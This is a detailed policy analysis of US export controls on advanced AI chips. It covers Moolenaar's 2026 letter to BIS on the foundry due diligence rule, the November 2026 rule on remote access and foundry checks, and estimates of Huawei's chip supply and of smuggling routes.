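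To show why this mattered, Moolenaar cited the Sophgo case, in which Huawei obtained dies through another company's orders. The case only partly fits the gap he described, because he called Sophgo "a Chinese design firm", and an order for such dies from an openly Chinese customer needs a license under either view of the worldwide requirement.

He also wrote that in October 2024 TechInsights had found TSMC's work in both the Ascend 910B and the 910C. News reports at the time concerned the 910B, and SemiAnalysis made the claim about both chips the following year.

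Moolenaar then wrote that the rule requires foundries and OSATs to presume that advanced chips are restricted AI chips "subject to a worldwide license requirement". He said the license requirement is part of the foundry rule, although it "first appeared" in the AI Diffusion Rule. He argued that foundries might therefore conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing both rules, which would "dramatically increase the risk" of another failure like Sophgo.

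Moolenaar could have made a stronger case for this reading. He did not cite BIS's preamble to the foundry rule or the fact that BIS required foundries to comply months before most of the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply.

Moolenaar treated the foundry rule's license requirement as still in force and asked BIS to confirm that it was. Warren had argued in her letter for the Senate Banking Committee that the administration had already removed the requirement. Moolenaar also praised Kessler's work and requested a briefing, whereas Warren had accused Kessler of mismanagement and demanded records under a statute.

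### First remedy: guidance for foundries

Moolenaar wrote that there were "at least two ways" to settle the matter. One was for BIS to issue guidance, like that of May 31, stating that the worldwide "regional stability" license requirement remained in effect for exports from front-end fabricators. Section 742.6 of the regulations controls advanced AI chips under the heading of regional stability.

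Guidance can only explain how BIS reads an existing license requirement, so this remedy depended on section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) still being in the regulations. Its main effect would have been to make it hard for a foundry to claim that it had relied on the 2025 announcement for anything it shipped after BIS said the requirement applied to foundries. Moolenaar made the same point when he wrote that guidance would stop companies from using the other interpretation "as cover" in enforcement cases.

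He called this "not a new action" because many companies already seemed to read the rule his way. But BIS would have had to qualify its May 31 guidance, which said it was still not enforcing the same paragraph for buyers without a headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It would have needed to explain why foundries were different, perhaps by citing their earlier compliance date.

This proposal was also worded more narrowly than the foundry rule. The presumption binds OSATs as well as foundries, but Moolenaar included OSATs only in his second remedy. If BIS had adopted his first proposal word for word, an OSAT that had to presume a finished package was a 3A090.a chip could still have argued that it needed no license to send the package to most countries. He also mentioned only "exports", so BIS would have had to add reexports and in-country transfers, which cover most of a Taiwanese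 foundry's deliveries.

### Second remedy: a rule that amends section 744.23

As an alternative, he proposed that BIS issue a regulation formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. He suggested that the same regulation could amend section 744.23 to "re-establish" a separate license requirement, also worldwide, for exports by foundries and OSATs. Section 744.23, which contained the headquarters-based requirement before 2025, is in the part of the regulations that controls shipments by end use and end user.

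A separate requirement there would bind foundries and OSATs, the companies that make and package the chips, without depending on the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could then remove the worldwide requirement for everyone else, as Moolenaar wanted, and keep it for them.

The amendment was essential to this plan because the worldwide requirement was in a paragraph that came from the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS only restored the older text, it would delete the requirement that Moolenaar wanted it to confirm.

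BIS would also have had to draft the new paragraph carefully, because many controls in that part of the regulations apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, about a forbidden use or user. A requirement with that condition would be much less useful against a front company with convincing paperwork.

The two remedies would have affected past shipments differently. A statement from BIS that the requirement "remains in effect" would have supported the view that the requirement had applied all along, although a foundry accused of an earlier violation could still have pointed to the 2025 announcement. A rule that claimed to "re-establish" the requirement might have helped such a foundry, because its lawyers could have argued that the requirement must have lapsed. BIS could have avoided this problem by saying in the preamble that it was only moving an existing requirement.

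Suppose BIS had issued the guidance on September 1, 2026, and a foundry in Taiwan had sent three batches of dies to an unlisted designer in Singapore without a license. The designer has no Chinese owner, but the foundry would have to presume that the dies fall under 3A090.a.

- For a batch shipped in July, the foundry could argue that it had relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
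- For a batch shipped in October, it would have no such defense, because BIS had by then told foundries that they needed a license.
- If BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November without putting another requirement in its place, a batch shipped in December would need no license at all.

With the amendment to section 744.23, the December batch would still need one. When Moolenaar wrote, BIS was planning to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule by September 30, so guidance alone might have helped for only a few weeks.

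### How quickly BIS could have acted

Guidance was the faster option because BIS can post it on its website without a comment period, and it had added to the May guidance after 17 days. The Commerce Department had reportedly dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers in June, so drafting does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

A rule takes longer, even though BIS can put one into force before taking comments. The U.S. Code provision that allows this, *Administrative procedure* (2024), also lets BIS skip the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Because the provision exempts most export control functions from the chapter companies usually use to challenge agency decisions in court, a foundry would have had little chance of delaying the rule with a lawsuit.

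Review inside the government takes longer, and BIS's withdrawn draft of early 2026 never completed it. BIS issued the rule rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 16, 102 days after Moolenaar's letter. That interval is weak evidence of his influence, since BIS had planned a rescission long before he wrote.

### The evidence for a risk

Moolenaar warned about what foundries might do, but wrote that TSMC and the others had "adhered to" the rule as far as his committee knew. He named no company that had dropped its checks and described no diversion after January 2025. The Sophgo orders came before the rule, so they help explain why BIS wrote it but are not evidence that the 2025 announcement had done any damage.

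His evidence that foundries were complying was thin too. He did not explain how the committee knew, and both of the letter's footnotes cite the same SemiAnalysis article about Huawei. He wrote that TSMC had "cut ties with other firms over similar concerns", again without naming the firms or giving a source. If so, TSMC seems to have become more careful since the Sophgo case, which makes it less likely that it would suddenly stop its checks.

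Even BIS might not have noticed if a foundry had quietly changed its practice. The quarterly reports cover authorized designers, while Moolenaar was worried about designers without BIS's approval. BIS normally learns of a large chip order from one of those designers through the foundry's license application. If a foundry decided it needed no license, BIS would see only a drop in applications, which could also result from a drop in orders.

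The argument for acting before anyone had found a violation is that a foundry that stopped applying the license requirement could promise unlisted designers faster delivery than its competitors, which would then be under pressure to do the same. But TSMC was already facing a possible $1 billion penalty over Sophgo, and the government has five years to bring a case, so a large foundry would be taking a considerable risk for customers that probably bring in only a small share of its revenue.

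On this evidence the danger was modest, but the request was also modest, and a short statement from BIS would have protected compliant foundries from being undercut. Moolenaar did not discuss the burden on honest designers in countries such as Malaysia, who would still need licenses for large chips.

### The request for a briefing

Moolenaar asked BIS to brief the committee's staff by August 31, 2026, on two subjects:

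1. BIS's plans and decision-making on clarifying the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.
2. Its investigations into chips that might have been diverted because companies had not observed the rule, and whether it had found any such diversion.

The first subject was broad enough to cover the guidance that the department had reportedly dropped in June, although Moolenaar did not mention it. On the second, he asked BIS for the evidence missing from his letter. This request was narrower than it looks, because a foundry can follow the rule and still be deceived. If a designer in Japan hid its Chinese owner and gave false performance figures, the foundry might complete every check and deliver the dies anyway.

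Moolenaar routinely requested briefings like this. Earlier in 2026, he had asked the State Department for one by May 4 on its efforts to stop Dutch shipments of chipmaking equipment to advanced Chinese plants. BIS could have discussed open investigations more freely in a private meeting than at a hearing. But a private meeting could not replace the public statement, because the foundries would have learned nothing from it.

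### The press release and the news coverage

The House Select Committee on China published excerpts from the letter on August 10 as *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026). The excerpts left out the request for a briefing and the sentence saying that foundries had followed the rule. Given the headline, a reader could easily have thought that chips were already getting through.

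The background note below the excerpts contains more serious mistakes. The committee's staff wrote that the Biden administration had "rolled" the license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries and the list of vetted customers into the AI Diffusion Rule in 2024. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and created the list of approved designers in the separate foundry rule a day later. The note also says that the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, although Moolenaar was asking BIS to rescind it formally. If the list had been part of a rule that no longer existed, BIS would have had little left to confirm.

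Alper (2026) broke the news for Reuters the same day. She correctly explained that the administration had declined to enforce a different regulation, which had cast doubt on the foundry rule. But she reported that Moolenaar had called the foundry rule "a critical step", when he had used those words for BIS's recent guidance on Chinese-owned buyers. *美의회, 中 첨단칩 우회 확보 차단 이행 촉구* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Herald Economy, repeated the mistake. This affects the tone of the letter, because Moolenaar used the phrase while thanking Kessler.

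Alper also saw the letter as a sign of growing concern in Congress, "even among Republicans", about the administration's more lenient approach to chips reaching China. Two other Republicans, Banks and Huizenga, had raised related complaints in June and July, so this is a fair description of the wider mood. The letter itself is weaker evidence of a split, because Moolenaar praised both the May guidance and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and offered to support BIS in either remedy.

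Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, published on August 11, reported that President Biden had "signed a law" requiring chipmakers to identify their end customers, but Congress passed no such law. BIS issued the rule under powers it already had, so it could also clarify or amend the rule without going to Congress.

Tom's Hardware also reported incorrectly that the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule and did not mention foundries. Moolenaar wanted to stop foundries from reading it as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule.

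The Russian state news agency Sputnik went further in its Chinese-language report of August 12, *美议员促商务部堵住漏洞，防先进芯片流入受制裁中企* (2026), saying that the administration had halted the rule in May 2025, before it formally took effect, and that Moolenaar wanted the government to restore it. In fact, the rule had been in effect since January 2025. Sputnik may have confused it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned two days before its main compliance date.

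### Responses to the letter

Alper reported that the Commerce Department, TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo did not respond to Reuters's requests for comment. None of them appears to have commented publicly on the letter since.

Sputnik ended its report with what it presented as an earlier statement by He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, who accused the United States of abusing export controls and harming Chinese companies. The statement was a general complaint about US policy, and the Chinese government does not seem to have replied to Moolenaar's letter.

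There is no known public record of the briefing, but BIS may have given it privately, since agencies often brief congressional staff in private and neither side has to announce it. BIS issued its new rule in November without first publishing the guidance that Moolenaar had proposed.

Moolenaar welcomed that rule the same day, calling it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The committee described the rule as a measure to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Neither the committee nor Moolenaar mentioned foundries, his August letter or a briefing, even though BIS had changed the foundry checks in the same rule.

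## What the November 2026 rule changed

In November 2026, BIS formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule and made the foundry checks stricter for designers in China and several other countries. It also appears to have dropped the worldwide license requirement that Moolenaar wanted to keep for foundries. As a result, a foundry now needs a license for many small chips that it could previously ship without one. It probably no longer needs a license for some large chips that the January 2025 text would have stopped.

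### Release and authorship

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. The interim final rule is open for comment for 60 days. The 60th day, January 18, 2027, is a federal holiday, and Morrison Foerster gives the deadline as January 19. The firm also notes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

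In its November 15 press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies do not usually say that others wrote their regulations, and BIS did not explain why others wrote this one. BIS is still the issuing agency, so it will have to interpret the text for companies and decide their license applications.

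The rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so the rule's "SI chips" are the AI chips of earlier rules.

A new control on data centers that rent out computing power drew most of the attention. BIS had treated such rentals as outside the export regulations since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 processors, and data centers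 already above it have 90 days to get a license.

BIS did not mention foundries in the press release. The news site CyberScoop also led with data centers. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) told readers to expect more scrutiny of chip sales to data centers.

### Fewer ways to overcome the presumption

BIS kept the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, and it kept the route by which a foundry accepts the datasheet of an approved or authorized designer. But it closed both routes that rely on a transistor count, by the foundry or by an approved OSAT, for designers in certain countries.

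The closure applies to designers located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. It also applies to designers in five countries that BIS singled out for their risk of diversion: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

The change affects Chinese designers most. The January 2025 rule already barred them from approved and authorized status. Unless BIS has relaxed that bar, a Chinese designer that orders an advanced logic chip from TSMC or Samsung can no longer overcome the presumption, so the foundry needs a license even if the chip is for a phone or a car. Whether this amounts to a ban depends on how BIS handles license applications.

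For designers in the five added countries, approval or authorization is reportedly the only route left. Nearly all will need approval, because none of the five is in the country groups whose companies can be authorized designers. A Japanese company with a design office in Malaysia might still qualify for authorization, but a Malaysian company would not.

New companies will find it difficult to get approval because they can show the deciding committee little history of export compliance or of buying advanced chips. BIS was already short of time to process applications in April 2026, and Southeast Asian designers that used to rely on the transistor count may now need to apply too.

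BIS says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced chip plants elsewhere. In its summary of the rule, BIS does not identify any company that had abused the transistor test.

The change is meant to stop a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each chip stays under the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips. Putting all the dies in one package would not have worked, because the limit applies to the whole package. The designer would have had to spread the work over several packages on a circuit board, where data moves between chips more slowly. The result would be a worse AI computer, though perhaps a useful one for a buyer that cannot get better chips.

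### One order under the old and the new text

In one example, a Malaysian start-up orders a camera chip with an estimated 10 billion transistors from a foundry in Taiwan. The start-up is not an approved designer and has no foreign parent.

Under the January 2025 text, an attestation from the foundry, or from an approved OSAT that packaged the chip, was enough to overcome the presumption. The chip could then go to Malaysia without a license for 3A090.a.

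Under the November 2026 rule, neither attestation counts, because the designer is in Malaysia. The foundry must treat the camera chip as a data-center AI chip, which now needs a license to go to Malaysia. The start-up can apply to become an approved designer, or the foundry can apply for a license. Shipping the chips to a warehouse in another country would not remove the license requirement if the foundry knew they were going on to Malaysia.

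The table shows how the result changes with the designer's country and the size of the chip. In every case, the foundry packages the chip in Taiwan and delivers it to the designer's own country, and the designer is neither approved nor authorized and has no foreign parent. The Philippines is not in any country group that BIS named or among the five added countries.

| Designer's country | Transistors in the package | January 2025 rule with the worldwide requirement enforced | November 2026 rule |
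|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 billion | No license | License |
| Malaysia | 10 billion | No license | License |
| Malaysia | 45 billion | License | License |
| Philippines | 10 billion | No license | No license |
| Philippines | 45 billion | License | Probably no license |

The last row depends on whether any worldwide requirement for foundries survived.

### The license requirements behind the presumption

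The presumption has force only when a 3A090.a chip needs a license. Four license requirements now stand behind it:

1. A license for shipments to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. Morrison Foerster describes this as a return to the requirements that applied before the AI Diffusion Rule.
2. A license for shipments to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.
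3. A license for shipments anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
4. A license for chips that the supplier knows are going to a data center covered by the new control on remote access.

The first two mostly depend on where the chip is going, which a foundry can see on the order, but the other two depend on facts that a front company would hide.

Under the second requirement, the foundry would now need a license to deliver dies with 45 billion transistors each to the hypothetical Singapore company that concealed a parent in Shenzhen. It would need the license even if it had no reason to doubt that the company's owners were local. BIS could then ask about the owners before any dies shipped.

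The exemption for US-owned recipients brings back a smaller version of the old problem. A Chinese buyer could register a holding company in the United States and present it as the parent of its Singapore subsidiary. The exemption would not legally apply, because the ultimate parent would still be Chinese, but the foundry might not know this. BIS could at least investigate the recipient, because the reports would include its name.

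### Whether a worldwide requirement for foundries remains

Moolenaar's second remedy was to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and add a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries and OSATs. BIS rescinded the rule but probably did not add the requirement.

In the preamble, BIS lists "rescinding the worldwide Regional Stability (RS) license requirement" among the rule's changes. It attributes that requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule and makes no exception for foundries. Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes a new worldwide requirement for foundries.

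BIS's explanation of the narrower routes also suggests that foundries no longer need a license for every destination. BIS says the routes affect designers "located in destinations which face a license requirement" for SI chips. If foundries still needed a license for every destination, that phrase would cover the whole world, and BIS would have no reason to single out certain countries.

A foundry can probably ship a presumed AI chip to the Philippines or Japan, or deliver one within Taiwan, without a license if the customer has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and the chip is not going to a data center covered by the new control. Moolenaar had asked about designers outside China that BIS had not approved. BIS has answered him for the countries it listed. In other countries, whether the foundry needs a license still depends on who really owns the customer.

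This could also reduce what BIS learns about designers in allied countries. If a foundry can deliver to Japan without a license, a Japanese designer has less reason to supply information for the quarterly reports in return for authorized status. The status still helps if the dies go to Malaysia for packaging, because the foundry then needs either a datasheet it can rely on or a license exception.

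BIS added one safeguard that applies in every country. To comply with the data center control, foreign foundries must investigate each customer thoroughly and look for anyone in Macau or a D:5 country who owns or controls it, even indirectly or through a minority stake. This partly answers the June complaint that BIS's guidance had placed no such duty on foundries. But a customer with convincing false records can pass the check, and the foundry then has no reason to apply for a license.

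How much the gap matters depends on how easily front companies can move. The five countries include the places that come up most in recent cases. Sophgo had a company in Singapore, and the server scheme Kessler described to Congress ran through Southeast Asia. A new company might attract more attention in a country with few chip designers than in Taiwan, where foundries have many small customers and it would be harder to spot.

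BIS plans to watch for diversion through other countries. It says it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements and Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion. BIS can use these measures to stop a second shipment only after it discovers the first. A worldwide license requirement would have involved BIS from the start, but it would also have required license applications for honest customers in every country.

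BIS went further on the transistor count than Moolenaar had asked. He wanted BIS to confirm or restore the license requirement and did not propose changing how the presumption could be overcome.

### What BIS kept from the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions and the control list entry for AI model weights. Morrison Foerster identifies two provisions that BIS kept, and both matter to foundries.

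License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets a foundry send AI chips from approved or authorized designers to qualifying companies for packaging. It became more important when BIS extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because all three have packaging plants.

The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which puts chips made abroad with US technology under US jurisdiction. A license requirement for Singapore would do little about chips made in Taiwan if US law did not cover their shipment to Singapore. BIS could have extended the older, narrower scope to the five countries one by one, but keeping the worldwide scope also covers any country the Commerce Secretary adds later.

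Congress can now review the rescission, which it could not do when GAO examined the matter in May. But a resolution disapproving the November rule would be awkward for the rule's critics, because it would bring back the AI Diffusion Rule, which Moolenaar opposed, and cancel the stricter foundry checks and the limits on remote access.

### Shipments made before November 19

BIS did not directly say whether the worldwide requirement had applied to foundries before it was rescinded. The answer still matters for penalties because a company can ordinarily be liable for breaking a regulation that was in force when it shipped the goods.

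Foundries could make a new argument from BIS's account of the AI Diffusion Rule. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS writes that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that BIS announced its rescission in May 2025. A foundry accused of shipping to an unlisted designer in early 2026 could quote this alongside the original announcement. It could then say that it had no reason to expect enforcement, since BIS now says the worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule.

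BIS could reply that foundries had been under the requirement since January 31, 2025, and that "never enforced" applies only to everyone else. That reply is harder to make now that BIS has rescinded the worldwide requirement as part of the AI Diffusion Rule without distinguishing the foundries' obligation from it.

Moolenaar's first remedy, guidance that the requirement "remains in effect", would have avoided much of this dispute for shipments made after it came out. The dispute matters less for orders from Chinese-owned companies, because BIS has consistently said since May 2026 that the older requirement for those buyers never lapsed.

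### Samsung and the Korean packaging companies

South Korean companies were particularly interested in the transistor routes. Besides Samsung, the Korean companies on BIS's original list of approved OSATs are Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. 이 calls the approved-OSAT route a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries, and reports fears that closing it will hurt Samsung's foundry business and the packaging companies.

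Suppose a Malaysian designer has its dies made in Taiwan and packaged by Nepes in South Korea. Nepes could previously attest to the transistor count and send the finished chips to Malaysia. It now has to presume they are AI chips and get a license before shipping them. The designer may decide that an approved OSAT no longer offers an advantage over an unlisted one.

Samsung is exposed both as a chipmaker and as a chip packager. It could lose more business from Chinese customers than from Southeast Asian ones, because China has many more companies that design advanced chips. Samsung should not lose these customers to TSMC, its main foreign competitor, because TSMC faces the same restrictions. The customers may instead turn to Chinese foundries, wait for a license, or redesign their chips for an older process that the presumption does not cover.

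The harm is limited because designers based in South Korea or another country that BIS did not list can still use the transistor count if they have no parent company in an affected country. An approved OSAT is also still useful to them.

Law firms have urged companies to prepare for the rule and to comment if they object to it. Morrison Foerster says that parts of the rule were unexpected and will have "major implications for a broad set of industries", and suggests that foundries, OSATs and chip designers consider raising concerns by the January deadline. A small designer in Malaysia or Thailand could ask BIS to reopen the transistor route for chips well below the limit, much as the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed in 2025 for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors.

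### Congress, Nvidia and the timing of the rule

Welcoming the rule in the House Select Committee on China's press release, Moolenaar also said that it closed loopholes China had been "exploiting for years" and that the most advanced US chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The second remark overstates the rule, because BIS will consider license applications under the new data center control case by case and could still approve some.

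Morrison Foerster describes the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of the administration's policy. The law firm presents the foundry changes as fallout from the "Jensen Huang affair", a reference to Nvidia's chief executive.

Work on the rule began before November. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a smaller replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule that officials might share with industry as soon as September, and BIS had been planning the rescission since 2025. Events in November may have affected some of the rule's details or when the administration released it, but they cannot explain why the administration was preparing a rule.

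There is no evidence that Moolenaar's letter caused the rule either. He sent it to Kessler at BIS, which says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The letter may have reached them, and pressure from Congress may have led the administration to include foundries in a rule that was mainly about data centers. But the foundry provisions do not follow his proposal closely. They restrict the transistor count, which he had not brought up, and appear to leave out the worldwide requirement, which was his main concern.

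## What customer checks have achieved, and what they cost

BIS tightened the foundry checks in November 2026, less than two years after they became mandatory. There is little public evidence of what the checks had achieved by then, because BIS has not published the foundries' reports and the best-documented diversion, Sophgo's, predates the rule.

### Signs of diversion since January 2025

None of the landmark cases in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 concerns chips diverted from a foundry. Public suspicions of such diversion are mostly about Huawei products, and the dies in them may be older than the rule.

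One of these products is the Kunpeng 930, a Huawei server processor that an X user took apart in August 2025. Some tech sites reported that its compute dies came from TSMC's 5-nanometer process and a supporting die from SMIC, China's leading foundry. TrendForce's *Huawei's 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) explains that others thought SMIC had made the compute dies too. Patel and colleagues believe TSMC made them, but they name no front company and give no production dates.

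If TSMC did make the dies, it probably started before the rule applied. From January 31, 2025, an unlisted designer's bare dies could go only to an approved OSAT unless the foundry had a license, so Huawei would have struggled to get them into a package with an SMIC die. The schedule would also have been tight, because TSMC needs about three months to turn a wafer into finished processors on 7-nanometer-class processes, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware, and Huawei then had to build and sell the product.

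A 2025 teardown of the Ascend 910C also found TSMC dies. Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that the die was the same one the teardown firm had analyzed before. This is consistent with the dies coming from the stock that Huawei obtained through Sophgo. Huawei is known to use chips long after they were made. In January 2024, Taipei Times (2024) reported that Huawei's newest laptop contained a TSMC chip from 2020. With a similar delay, a die diverted in 2025 might not turn up in a teardown until 2028 or later.

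TSMC dropped at least one suspicious customer before the foundry rule took effect, probably because of the Sophgo investigation. On January 13, 2025, DigiTimes reported that TSMC had cut off PowerAIR, a Singapore company, for possibly supplying Huawei. BIS put PowerAIR on the Entity List three days later, the day the rule took effect.

Huawei's chip designs suggest that it did not expect a secret supply from TSMC, and they are a better clue than the lack of known cases. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two of about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature process like SMIC's, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller ones because it expected to depend on SMIC. A company with a secret supply from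 TSMC would have had less reason to shrink them. Even if Huawei has no such supply, the foundry rule may not be the reason, because TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo and the Commerce Department had already ordered TSMC to stop sending AI chips to China.

The 910C's die would have failed the rule's transistor test. At 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a typical density for a 7-nanometer process, a 665-square-millimeter die has an estimated 60 billion transistors, twice the limit of 30 billion. The 950's smaller die would fail too. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a 400-square-millimeter die would have about 45 billion. To pass at that density, a Huawei package could have no more than about 265 square millimeters of logic.

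### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. They rejected a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. Epoch AI puts the 2025 total at 800,000. Both estimates are based on how many processors Huawei could build from the logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) available to it. Epoch AI takes some of its memory data from SemiAnalysis, which published the earlier estimate, so their close agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

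Their figures also show how much Huawei could have owed to TSMC. Of the 2025 processors, 653,000 were 910Cs, with two dies each. If the rest had one die each, that year's output needed

(2 × 653,000) + 152,000 = 1,458,000 dies

Most of the 2024 processors were single-die 910Bs, so that year's output needed between 507,000 and about 760,000 dies. Output for 2024 and 2025 together needed 2.0 to 2.2 million, or 2.5 to 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes. The nearly three million dies from TSMC could therefore have supplied all of Huawei's AI processors in those two years. SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but the exact split between SMIC and TSMC is not public. Patel and colleagues say only that output would have been "much lower" without TSMC's dies.

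They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. Each 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China had about 13 million foreign stacks, most of them from Samsung, which shipped seven million in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and those controls taking full effect.

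For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million processors. It adds up what each source of memory could support:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch AI calls them "highly speculative" because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. Anonymous sources in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave a lower figure of up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies in stock, which would be enough for only 800,000 processors with two dies each.

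Patel and colleagues had expected output to fall in 2026. They calculated that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei partly avoided the shortage by designing the 950PR for processing prompts, which depends less on fast memory than generating answers does.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still limits how many processors Huawei can make for more demanding work. SMIC's low yields and a production time of about eight months from wafer to finished processor also hold Huawei back. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in computing power, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce.

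### What a second Sophgo would add

If another front company obtained 2.9 million dies of the same kind, they would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. Each 910C has about 79% of an H100's peak speed, so together they would be equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, which is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. But the processors would need 11.6 million stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, so most of the dies would have to be stored.

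If memory limits the number of processors Huawei can make, it gains most by making each one more powerful. TSMC's 3-nanometer process fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best, so a smaller order of dies made on that process could be more useful to Huawei than a repeat of the 7-nanometer order.

The value of diverted dies should also rise as China makes more memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then the weakness of Huawei's logic dies will hold it back more. So the danger that foundry checks address is smaller now than in 2023 but will probably grow.

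### Smuggled servers and rented computers

Chinese companies can also get computing power by smuggling finished AI chips. The Southeast Asian scheme that Kessler described to Congress involved $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, a US company, according to the March 2026 indictment. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

If all that money had gone on Nvidia processors at $40,000 each, roughly the price of a B300, it would have bought 62,500. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average Nvidia processor sold in 2026 is worth about 3.9 H100s, so the shipment would equal up to 240,000 H100s. Both assumptions are generous, but the total is still only about a fifth of the computing power Sophgo's dies could provide. The servers, however, were ready to use, with memory and mature software, while Huawei had to find memory for every die it bought.

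Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad may have been larger. If they totaled hundreds of thousands of chips, as an industry source told Reuters, and most of those were Blackwell processors, their combined computing power could be comparable to that of the Sophgo dies.

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting computers abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could rent Blackwell processors from Oracle and Google, according to Patel and colleagues, and trained its Seed models in the United States. Rented computers are less useful for serving customers in China, because Beijing restricts sending data abroad in bulk. The United States can't recall a die once it has reached China, but it can cut off access to a rented data center, as BIS began to do with its November rule.

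Published data are too incomplete to rank these routes by size. But closing the foundry route would leave the others open, and smuggled memory now matters more to Huawei than smuggled logic. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme, which they believe has ended, to ship HBM into China inside packages with non-functional chips. The transistor test is poorly suited to stopping this because it doesn't count memory, and smugglers can make the non-functional chips as small as they like.

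### BIS's capacity to check

GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2012, but no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Its headcount fell by 101, or 19%, between 2024 and early 2026, according to government personnel data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS lost at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. A person familiar with the bureau said that many of those who left were disgruntled and unwilling to change how they worked.

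In a letter of July 29, 2026, Warren wrote that BIS's work appeared to have "ground to a halt" and asked how many employees had left since January 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The 20% staff loss she cited is for the whole Commerce Department, but the loss at BIS is close to that, according to personnel data.

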